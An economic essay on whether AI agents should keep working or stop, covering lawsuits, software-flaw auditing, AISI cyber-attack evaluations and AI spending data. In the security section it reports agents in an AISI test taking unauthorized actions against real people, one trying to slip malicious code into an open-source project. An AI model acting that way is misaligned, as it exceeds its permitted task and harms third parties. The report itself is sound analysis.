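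AI's effect on legal tasks is better documented than its effect on lawsuits. *Hyperlaw* (Thompson, 2026) cites one study in which AI made legal tasks 12% to 32% faster and another in which it raised law students' productivity by as much as 130%. It also cites a 27-country survey in which the share of lawyers working in offices that use AI rose from 22% to 40% in a year.

Thompson expects cheaper litigation to send more disputes to trial. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks she has a 65% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks her chance is 50%. If a trial costs each of them $10,000, she will accept anything above $55,000 and he will pay up to $60,000, so they can settle. If AI halves their costs, she wants at least $60,000 and he will pay no more than $55,000, so they go to trial.

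This conflicts with the argument about rising effort. If both sides spend their savings on more work, a trial still costs each $10,000 and they can still settle. Thompson's effect should therefore be strongest in simple cases, where useful work is limited, and the effect Curl and colleagues describe should be strongest in complex ones. Thompson adds that cheaper and more complete contracts could prevent some disputes, so lawsuits should increase most clearly in areas such as accidents and defamation, where the parties usually have no contract.

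A client in this kind of race may want an agent that works longer, but not one that cares only about winning. In discovery, a party searches its own files for evidence that could help its opponent. An agent that cared only about winning would have a reason to overlook that evidence, and the court would punish the client for it.

### People without a lawyer

The strongest objection to an arms race is that many people aren't yet competing. In Tullock's contest, a party whose opponent makes one unit of effort raises its chance of winning from zero to 50% with its own first unit, but a second unit adds only 17 points. AI that gives both sides one more unit of effort therefore helps most where one side had none.

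More than 70% of defendants in American debt collection cases lose because they never respond, although Curl and colleagues say that many of the claims have no merit and that responding isn't complicated. New York has a tick-box form, but it asks whether the defendant wants to rely on "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue, which a chatbot could explain in seconds. Answering the claim is a bounded task, since one adequate response prevents an automatic loss.

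The benefit depends on whether the law allows AI to give legal advice. American states restrict legal advice from anyone who isn't a licensed lawyer, and it is unclear how those rules apply to AI. A non-profit called Upsolve won a court order protecting volunteers who helped people with the New York form, but an appeals court overturned it.

Cheaper paperwork also helps the people who sue. The number of debt cases in the United States rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made it easier to buy debts and file claims in bulk. Some courts responded by leaving cases to assistants or accepting weak evidence. Being able to answer a claim helps a defendant only if someone reads the answer carefully.

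### Limits on length and time

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel predicts that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold, which Curl and colleagues describe as a very rough but conservative estimate. Judges could respond by taking longer or delegating more. Courts could also charge higher fees or make it harder to sue, as Thompson suggests, though this would keep out people with good claims but little money. Hiring enough judges would be expensive. Arbel calculates that moving all $2.7 billion of American civil legal aid to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

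Courts already limit how much each side can submit. In the American federal system, a main brief on appeal can usually have at most 13,000 words, and each side can normally question up to ten witnesses before trial. These limits stop lawyers from winning by submitting more material and protect the judge's time. But the word limit doesn't restrict how much work goes into a brief, so an AI agent could write 1,000 briefs of 13,000 words and submit the best.

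Suppose one side picks the best of 1,000 drafts and the other the best of 100, all from the same model, and the judge always rules for the side with the better brief. The first side then wins about 91% of the time (1,000/1,100). Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the drafts, so the word limit doesn't change the contest.

Real judges aren't that precise, and the merits and luck also affect the result. Suppose the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, and everything else that affects the verdict varies three times as much as draft quality. The side with 1,000 drafts now wins only about 60% of the time. Going from 1,000 drafts to 10,000 would add about 7.5 percentage points, so in most cases the client would soon have good reason to stop adding drafts. In a $1 billion case, though, those points would be worth $75 million.

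Deadlines restrain AI agents less than they restrain lawyers, because an agent can produce thousands of drafts in the two weeks allowed for a reply. Limits on hearing time are more effective because they ration the attention of the judge and jury, which AI doesn't increase.

Courts can more reliably turn a race into a bounded task by removing the comparison between the two sides. American federal judges can appoint a "special master" to manage discovery, or a neutral expert, paid by both parties, to answer a disputed technical question. The neutral expert only has to give a sound answer, while two rival experts would still have to beat each other even if each were limited to 20 pages. Courts can't do this for the question of who should win, because each side has a right to argue its own case.

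## Software security: does the search for flaws stop paying?

A slightly weaker brief can still win a lawsuit, but a single flaw in a program can let an attacker in, so defenders have to close every flaw that an attacker might find and use.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each. The chance of a break-in is 99.9%. Fixing the first flaw lowers it by 0.1 percentage points, and fixing the last lowers it from 50% to zero. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of finding each flaw, the first fix lowers the risk by 0.9 points and the last by 1.0. The last fix is worth at least as much as the first, for the same reason that a reliable step in O-ring production is worth more when the other steps are also reliable.

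Searching costs defenders money, though, and flaws get harder to find as fewer remain. Suppose a program has 16 flaws. Each round of auditing costs the same and has a 50% chance of finding each remaining flaw. An attacker then has a 50% chance of finding each flaw the audits missed.

| Rounds of auditing | Average flaws left | Chance of no break-in | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
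| 0 | 16 | 0.0% | – |
| 1 | 8 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.8% | 10.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 35.6% | 23.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 60.2% | 24.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 77.7% | 17.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 88.2% | 10.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 93.9% | 5.7 |

Returns from searching for flaws increase over the first four rounds and diminish after that. Two rounds add little safety, and after seven there is little left to gain. After ten rounds, there is a 98% chance that no flaws remain, in which case even an attacker with unlimited money can't get in.

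### Do programs run out of flaws?

The table assumes that each round of auditing leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. Rescorla questioned this in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, using data on about 1,400 flaws in widely used software. He found no clear decline in the rate at which people reported flaws as the software aged in one version each of four operating systems, including Windows NT and Solaris. Even when he pooled all the data, which he thought exaggerated any decline, half of the flaws took about 2.5 years to come to light. He acknowledged that the supply of flaws might not be shrinking at all.

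The data in an earlier study often left out older versions that had the same flaw. So in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter traced each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, to the version that introduced it. People reported 140 flaws over 7.5 years, and 62% of them had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set.

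Ozment and Schechter estimated that after years of work by a careful team, people had found about 68% of the original flaws, leaving roughly 40 out of 130. If an attacker had a 1% chance of finding each flaw, the risk of a break-in through these flaws would have fallen from 73% to 34%.

Reports of flaws can also fall because people stop looking, and Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard anyone had looked. At OpenSSL, which provides encryption for much of the internet, reports rose because people looked harder after a severe flaw called Heartbleed came to light in 2014. Developers had found and fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), which concludes that a low count of known flaws may only mean that a project's developers have made little effort to find them.

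In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. Both became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code, so adding code still adds flaws. Suppose each release adds four flaws, and the developers then run one round of auditing that finds and fixes half of the flaws present. The number left after each audit settles at four. With three rounds per release, it settles at about 0.6. Developers in this position need a steady auditing budget, but not a growing one.

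### How often two parties find the same flaw

The value of a fix depends on how many other flaws remain. The next table again assumes that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each flaw.

| Flaws at the start | Chance of a break-in | Chance after fixing 50 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 98.9% |

Nobody can count the flaws that remain, but how often separate searchers find the same one gives a hint. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses data on more than 200 working attacks that a private group developed over 14 years. Each attack used a zero-day, a flaw for which nobody has released a fix. The attacks stayed usable for an average of 6.9 years. Outsiders typically found 5.7% of the flaws within a year and 40% over the 14 years.

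Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap. Flaws may be so common that two searchers seldom find the same one, so fixing one barely helps. Or each flaw may be very hard to find, so leaving one unfixed carries little risk. Leaving many unfixed is riskier. If outsiders had an independent 5.7% chance of finding each of 100 flaws in a year, they would almost certainly find at least one.

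Other evidence suggests that overlap is more common. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that separate parties discovered the same flaw in 12.7% of more than 2,600 cases, and in 21.9% of cases on Android phones. The two datasets probably differ because people who keep flaws secret may search in different places from people who report them. The RAND lifetimes may not be typical either. Brown, of the security company Exodus, estimated an average shelf life closer to one year in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*.

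These rates matter because announcing a fix also tells attackers about the flaw, and many users install fixes late. In Rescorla's model, publishing a fix reduces total harm only if

p·(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub,

where p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw themselves, C_priv is the harm they would do while it was secret, and C_pub is the harm that follows publication. With p at 40%, publishing pays only if C_priv is more than 1.5 times C_pub. Rescorla thought that secret attacks did much less harm than public ones, since few people know about them. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange with Rescorla (2004), Birger Toedtmann objected that this left out automated attacks on a large scale.

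AI could raise all three quantities. If attackers and defenders search with the same model, they are more likely to find the same flaws, which raises p. AI agents could let a small group exploit a secret flaw widely, which raises C_priv. They also help attackers exploit the flaw revealed by a published fix before users install it, which raises C_pub. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes a case in which a cheap model turned the public details of a Chrome browser fix into a working attack in eight hours for about $20. Installing fixes faster lowers C_pub, which makes finding flaws more worthwhile.

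### What more computing buys an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures what models can do with larger budgets. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

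Models kept making progress as their budgets rose, up to the budget limit, but this doesn't show increasing returns. Progress would also keep rising if each step took twice as many tokens as the last, and larger budgets would then soon stop being worthwhile. With only 10 attempts, 3 successes are also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

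Crosley collects AISI's later results. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts, though chance could account for much of the improvement. It also completed a second simulation, an attack on a power plant, in 3 of 10. By July, four publicly available models with private weights had finished the corporate attack, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had finished it in 1 of 10. GLM-5.2, also open-weight, kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, so extra tokens did not help every model.

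Attempts cost less than people first thought. An early estimate of $12,500 per attempt priced all 100 million tokens at Mythos Preview's output rate, which is five times its input rate. In July, AISI reported that a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the attack. Crosley estimates from the difference in list prices that an attempt with Mythos Preview would cost a few hundred dollars. At $425 per attempt and a 30% success rate, a successful attack would cost about $1,400 in computing.

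### Is defence a spending race?

The $12,500 estimate came from Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The title refers to the system behind some cryptocurrencies in which computers compete by doing more calculations than their rivals. Breunig argues that if models keep finding flaws for as long as someone pays, then securing a system means spending more tokens on finding flaws than attackers will. Attackers' spending depends on what a successful attack is worth, so cheaper tokens don't end the competition. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took this as a strong incentive to spend as much as possible on security reviews. A buyer who acts on that incentive would seem to want an agent that never stops looking for flaws.

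The conclusion holds only if the flaws don't run out. In the first table, a defender who pays for ten rounds is very probably safe however much an attacker spends. How much each side spends relative to the other matters only while flaws remain that both could find.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, made a related objection. He argues that a search for the numbers that proof of work requires is certain to succeed with enough computing, whereas a model that keeps rereading the same code eventually runs out of new lines of reasoning and is then limited by its ability. His example is a flaw in OpenBSD that can be found only by seeing how three separate weaknesses combine. He reports that weaker models claimed to find it, but they were matching familiar patterns without understanding the connection. Somewhat stronger models made fewer false claims and so were less likely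 to report any flaw there. This was an informal test on one flaw, but the stalled GLM-5.2 fits his argument, as do the Erdős problems that repeated attempts failed to solve.

Suppose the defender's model can recognize only 12 of the program's 16 flaws, so four remain however often it runs. An attacker with a better model that has an even chance of finding each of those four gets in 94% of the time. If both sides have the same model, the defender can find every flaw the attacker can.

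A commenter on the post *AI cybersecurity is not proof of work* asked whether a model is better because of its size, its training or the number of tokens it may use. If it is mostly the number of tokens, Breunig is closer to the truth. AISI's results suggest that both the model and the number of tokens matter. The best models made more progress with more tokens, up to 100 million, but extra tokens did not bring a weaker model to their level.

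Defenders therefore benefit from early access to the best model. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview only to makers of critical software. According to Crosley, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models in attacking computer systems. A defender with early access has about that long to find flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes.

Breunig also thinks that widely used open-source software will be safer than code that one company writes for itself, because its users can share the cost of auditing it. He notes that a flaw in such software is also worth more to attackers. If the flaws run out, open-source software will still be safer, because attackers will have nothing left to find even with their larger budgets. Its advantage may disappear if the flaws don't run out, since both sides will spend more.

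### What AI-assisted audits found

Crosley reports Anthropic's claim that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models were public. The count doesn't show what share of all the flaws they found. An earlier audit with Anthropic's Claude Code found a flaw that had been in the Linux operating system for 23 years, so old code still contained some.

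AISI published a smaller but more detailed case in July. A model searched a copy of AISI's research platform and found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. The whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. Picking out the important reports took the judgement of AISI's most experienced engineers, so their time was the scarce resource.

False reports become a bigger problem as flaws become rarer. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 parts of a program, detects 90% of the flawed parts and wrongly reports 5% of the sound ones. If ten parts are flawed, it produces nearly 60 reports, of which nine are correct. If only one part is flawed, it produces about 51, of which at most one is correct. If an engineer paid $100 an hour takes two hours to check a report, the cost of confirming each real flaw rises from $1,300 to $11,300. A defender may reasonably stop searching at that point, even if tokens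 are free.

The engineer also has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects can receive even correct reports faster than they can fix the flaws. A longer search then adds to the queue without making the software safer, unless it helps the volunteers decide which flaws to fix first.

### Can the job have an end?

Some methods rule out whole classes of flaws, which could make part of the work a bounded task. Many flaws come from programs that read or write memory they shouldn't, and memory-safe programming languages prevent most of these errors. If half of a program's flaws were memory errors, rewriting it in such a language would remove as many flaws as one round of auditing does in the first table, and new code written in it would also be free of them.

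How much a memory-safe language helps depends on the program. Shi and colleagues found that developers of OpenBSD and Firefox often mismanaged memory. But Collicutt estimates in *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* that most of OpenBSD's security flaws have other causes, and that the share due to unsafe memory use is less than half the share Microsoft and Mozilla found in their own software. He describes his analysis as too small to be conclusive. Memory-safe languages don't prevent logic errors, such as showing one customer another customer's records.

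Machine-checked proofs, like those in mathematics, can also cover errors of logic. A developer states exactly what the program must never do, and the work ends when the checker accepts a proof that it never does. But the statement may omit something, as the formal version of the Poincaré conjecture did. The proof also doesn't cover stolen passwords, and developers have to update it whenever they change the program. Proofs make checking the code a bounded task, but deciding what to prove remains open-ended.

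For most defenders, a wide search with a good filter seems enough. A scanner can check a fixed list of files and report a flaw only after demonstrating it on a test copy. This removes most false reports but misses real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. It also makes attacks that combine several weaknesses harder to find, so an agent that plans over many steps has an advantage with those. AISI's agents planned this way with a fixed target and a fixed budget.

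Those limits don't keep an agent within its task. According to Crosley, AISI disclosed in August 2026 that agents with internet access took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of one security test. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm. It had turned off the developers' safeguards for these tests, so customers would not ordinarily use the models this way.

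Defenders therefore also have to limit what an agent can reach, most simply by running it on an isolated copy of their system. But important flaws may not show up in a copy that differs from the real system. So a firm that wants a complete search has a reason to let the agent into the live system, where its mistakes would do the most damage.

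## How much of the economy has convex payoffs?

Much of the work in software security, finance, law and drug companies consists of tasks that can be finished, so adding up the industries with supposedly convex payoffs overstates the amount of convex work. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the true amount. The closest figures cover unusually profitable companies, but companies can be very profitable without convex payoffs.

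The rough estimate below combines the size of each industry with a guess at how much of its work is convex. It counts a task as convex if its value rises steeply with quality, its prize depends on rank, or its payoff works like an option. This is generous, because a rank-based payoff is convex only over part of its range.

### The size of the industries

Economists measure an industry's size by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other industries. A bank's legal bill therefore counts only once, as part of the law firm's value added. FRED's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), from a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts finance and insurance at 8.0% of American GDP in the third quarter of 2025. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2025) puts legal services at $388 billion in 2024, or about 1.3% of GDP. The other figures in the table are round approximations.

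| Industry or activity | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 8.0% |
| Software and computer services | 3.5% |
| Research and development in all industries | 3.5% |
| Legal services | 1.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1.0% |
| Total | 17.3% |
| Research by software and drug companies, counted twice above | −1.5% |
| Total without double counting | 15.8% |

Finance can look much larger than this because official statistics often group it with real estate. YCharts' *US GDP* (2026) puts the combined group at 21.7% of GDP, but real estate and rental make up more than three-fifths of that.

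### From industries to tasks

Most people in these industries do work with bounded payoffs. Insurers settle claims, banks open accounts, and lawyers draft routine contracts. Some work with convex payoffs is outside these industries, such as running large companies, advertising, and professional sport. The next table gives a low, middle and high guess for each kind of work.

| Work | Share of GDP | Part counted as convex (low, middle, high) | Convex work as % of GDP (low, middle, high) |
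|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 8.0% | 5%, 15%, 30% | 0.4, 1.2, 2.4 |
| Software and computer services | 3.5% | 5%, 15%, 100% | 0.2, 0.5, 3.5 |
| Research in other industries | 2.0% | 15%, 33%, 100% | 0.3, 0.7, 2.0 |
| Legal services | 1.3% | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 1.0% | 10%, 20%, 50% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Top management, advertising, sport and entertainment | – | – | 0.3, 1.0, 2.5 |
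| Total | | | 1.4, 4.0, 11.6 |

In finance, the low case covers little more than trading. The middle case adds investment management and deal-making, and the high case adds some lending and insurance, where better forecasts of losses increase earnings on every loan or policy. In research, the low case counts only basic research, about 15% of American research spending. The middle case adds applied research, and the high case adds development, which is most of the total. In law, the low case covers the largest lawsuits, and the high case covers half of all legal work. In pharmaceuticals, the low and middle cases cover choosing diseases, targets and tests, and leave out manufacturing and selling approved drugs.

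The last kind of work is the hardest to estimate. If the 500 best-paid chief executives of 2004 each earned $8.34 million, the median that Gabaix and Landier used, together they earned about $4 billion, or 0.03% of GDP. An estimate near 1% of GDP must therefore include many layers of managers below them, as well as advertisers, athletes and performers.

The total depends most on how much software work counts as convex. Moving software alone from the middle guess to the high one raises the total from 4.0% to 7.0% of GDP. The same change adds 1.5 points for management, advertising and sport, 1.3 for research and 1.2 for finance. The legal and pharmaceutical guesses hardly matter because those industries are small.

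The middle case counts only 15% of the software industry's work as having convex payoffs, because many programmers maintain internal systems, such as a company's payroll, which no customer chooses over a rival's. Once the payroll system pays people correctly and on time, further improvements add little. The argument for counting all software work is that a program costs almost nothing to copy, so a better one can reach many more customers.

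Leaving out prizes for rank also lowers the middle estimate, from 4.0% to 2.5% if competing for such prizes makes up all the convex legal work and half of the convex work in finance, management, advertising and sport. All these figures concern payoffs to quality. The share of work in which each further hour of effort is worth more than the last is smaller still, since returns to effort eventually diminish in trading, lawsuits and drug screening.

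### Wages

American employers paid their employees $15.7 trillion in 2025, according to Big Technology (2026). GDP was about $31 trillion, so the middle estimate of 4% of GDP is about $1.2 trillion. If two-thirds of that goes to the employees who do convex work, they receive $0.8 trillion, or 5% of all pay. If they earn four times the average, they make up little more than 1% of employees. A small group can therefore do most of the convex work, which may be why the subject gets so much attention in discussions of top pay.

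Estimates based on top incomes are much larger. The richest 1% of American families received 10% of national income in 1979 and 22% in 2017, according to Outlook Business' *Scaling peaks*. The top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and later 60%. The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh argued in 2013 that pay had risen at the top of many unrelated occupations, including executives, hedge fund managers, lawyers and athletes. They took this as a sign that technology and larger markets had raised the return to talent.

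Their argument makes it less likely that the rise came from something specific to one occupation, such as careless boards. But a larger market can raise top pay even when each buyer's payoff is linear, as with chief executives, and much income at the top comes from owning businesses and other assets. The 22% share is therefore a poor measure of how much work has convex payoffs.

### Profits

The closest published figure is for profits. McKinsey calculated that the world's "superstar" firms earned $3.5 trillion before tax, which was 22% to 25% of all corporate earnings and 13% to 15% of the global economic surplus. If all of those earnings, and no other firm's, came from convex payoffs, about a quarter of corporate profits would depend on them. But firms can also earn high profits from scale, brands, patents or customers who find it hard to switch.

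*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) argues that superstar firms explain much of the fall in workers' share of income. Suppose one firm pays out 70% of its value added in wages and another pays 40%. If each has half the market, workers receive 55% of the total. If the second firm's market share grows to 70%, workers receive 49%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays. SciTechDaily quotes Autor calling the result a "winner-take-most setting" and reports that labour's share is not falling at the typical firm.

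A winner-take-most market gives firms a steep reward for getting ahead. If customers can easily compare prices, a firm with slightly lower costs can take much of its rivals' business. But the steep payoff goes to the seller, not its customers, and the same is true for the developer of the best AI agent.

### Social value

The domains rank differently by their benefit to society. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the gain from new technology between 1948 and 2001 went to the firms that produced it. He found that they kept a minuscule fraction, which Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004) gives as 2.2% of the total surplus, meaning the value to society above the cost of producing the innovation.

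At that rate, innovations that earned their makers $1 billion in extra profit created about $45 billion in total value for society. A lawsuit that wins a company $1 billion mostly moves money from one company to another. Measured by social value, research therefore makes up far more of the convex total than in the tables, and litigation and races between trading firms make up far less.

Nordhaus inferred this estimate from figures for the whole economy, and individual industries may differ widely, since a drug patent protects an invention better than most patents do. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports his supporting observation that the after-tax return on capital at non-financial companies averaged 5.9% a year over four decades, close to the cost of capital. Large innovation profits would have raised that return. But competition in ordinary business also keeps returns near the cost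 of capital, so the observation is consistent with his estimate but doesn't confirm it.

If innovators keep so little of the value they create, a firm has less reason to keep searching indefinitely than the full value of its discoveries would suggest. Suppose another month of search costs $10 million and would produce $100 million of value for society. A firm that keeps 2.2% of that value would gain only $2.2 million, so it would stop. A public funder that counts the whole benefit would continue. Governments and charities that fund research might therefore want more persistent agents than companies do, though they can also set a budget and an end date.

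### What companies buy AI for

AI sales show where customers already find agents worth paying for. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that companies were spending on AI at an annual rate of $177 billion by September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. Of the $177 billion, $77.3 billion went to applications, including $34.0 billion for coding and $25.0 billion for chatbots and general assistants.

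In July, the research firm Gartner (2026) forecast a much smaller market, with $64 billion of spending on AI models and platforms in 2026. Its categories exclude many applications, which explains some of the gap. But it expected companies to spend only about $28 billion on generative models in all of 2026, and Anthropic alone had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Menlo's total is probably closer to the truth, even though Menlo gains from optimism about AI.

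Other data show a similar concentration on coding. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses spending records from the corporate-card company's American business customers. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study of the actions agents took through the company's public interface. Almost half of those actions were in software engineering, and no more than a few percent each were in finance, sales and customer service.

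Finance, the largest industry in the first table, has a small share of this activity. Some trading firms may run their own models, which Anthropic's data would not cover. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) lists quantitative trading among the uses of its coding agent, Claude Code, that gain the most share at weekends. This suggests that many of the people who trade with it are hobbyists.

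In the same report, the most common products of work conversations in Anthropic's chat and office tools are documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). People usually want these to be good enough to send or use, and a brilliant email is rarely worth much more than a clear one.

Even scientists, whose best results can be worth far more than the rest, mostly use AI for steps with a clear endpoint. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes 207,049 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on it. Scientists surveyed for the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data above data analysis in importance for results.

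### Does more valuable work get more computing?

If the most valuable work had convex payoffs, customers might devote far more computing to it. Anthropic's June report compares the tokens used in work conversations with the hourly pay of the occupation that normally does the task. Conversations matched to the highest-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the lowest-paid third. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use 2.5 times as many tokens.

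This relationship is noisy. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks use one-twentieth as many tokens. Differences in what the conversations produce explain 44% of the relationship, since building an app takes more computing than explaining something. So valuable work uses more computing, but mostly because the jobs are longer. The data don't show whether customers keep paying for improvements after the job is good enough.

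Prices give a better hint. Menlo Ventures reports that open-source models account for 19% of the tokens that companies use but only 4% of their spending, so many companies pay over five times as much per token for a better model. Ramp reports that the most capable models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, but expects customer support to rely more on cheap, fast models.

Bounded tasks would produce this difference between departments. A support agent that resolves most questions correctly gains little from the best model. Coding agents still make enough mistakes that a better model is worth paying for, as in the middle rows of the table of 100-step jobs, where the gains are large but bounded.

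### The concentration claim

Menlo's spending figures allow a direct test of whether the most valuable AI work is convex. The table applies guesses like the earlier ones to the $77.3 billion that companies spend on AI applications.

| | Part of coding counted as convex | Part of other spending counted as convex | Convex share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle | 15% | 10% | 12% |
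| High | 100% | 10% | 50% |

In the middle case, the convex share of AI spending is three times the convex share of GDP, because so much AI spending goes to software. Even so, about seven-eighths of AI spending goes to work without convex payoffs. The claim that the most valuable AI work is convex is nearly true only if almost all coding counts as convex.

Most coding tasks look bounded. In its research on Claude Code, Anthropic counts a session as successful if the person achieved what they set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. It estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings, which usually describe a job with an agreed result, and found that the typical task became about 25% more valuable over seven months. Agents are therefore taking on larger jobs, but someone can still describe these jobs in advance and check them at the end.

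Menlo gives a similar explanation, that companies spend most where agents can act, learn the workflow and produce results that someone can verify. Benchmarks of paid work are also biased toward verifiable results. In OpenAI's 2025 benchmark GDPval, experts compared AI answers with professionals' answers on tasks from 44 occupations. Each task has a defined product that an expert can judge immediately, so a high score is little evidence about work whose value takes years to emerge.

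So today's spending partly reflects what AI systems can do and what customers can check, as well as what the work is worth. If agents became good at choosing drug targets or running companies, spending could move there quickly, as it did with customer support. But spending on many small tasks can also grow very large without any convex payoff. A company with twice as many software faults can buy twice as many fixes, and it doesn't need an agent that keeps improving a fix that works.

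Customer spending is also very unequal. In Ramp's data, the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The median firm in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. Heavy spending by a few firms doesn't by itself show that payoffs are convex. A firm that employs mostly programmers has more work for these agents, and some of the biggest buyers may resell the models inside their own products.

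The firms in the top 1% are largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, though, and their investors have a payoff like an option. An agent may therefore do bounded tasks for a company whose total payoff is convex. The company gains from trying more products quickly, which it can do with many agents that each finish a feature and stop.

### Demand that sales don't show

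If coding had increasing returns for most customers, their spending should keep accelerating as models improve, but its growth has recently slowed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, so quarterly growth fell from 147% to 45%. Demand for Claude Code may be close to saturation, but the slowdown may have other causes, such as competition from OpenAI or falling prices. Ramp reports that the average price per token fell 21% in one month, and that engineering teams were using more AI but spending less on it than in the summer.

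Developers may also want long-running agents for a reason unrelated to convex payoffs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay according to how much they use its models. These customers pay the developer more if an agent keeps working after a job is good enough. Gartner reports that customers are watching usage and cost more closely, but those who can't tell useful extra work from waste may not notice the problem for some time.

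AI companies' use of their own agents is the strongest candidate for convex demand, but these sales figures omit it because the companies don't buy those agents. According to Mint, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (TheZvi, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus, describes Anthropic's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. TheZvi writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

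A company in that position is competing for rank, and its payoff could rise steeply because a better research agent may help build the next one. It also controls the agents' instructions and budgets and has the technical skill to run them for as long as it likes. A prospectus is meant to persuade investors, so the claim that the company must win this race may be exaggerated. AI research is a small part of the economy either way, but if the eventual gains were large enough, a few laboratories could create more demand for maximizing agents than all the customers in Menlo's figures.
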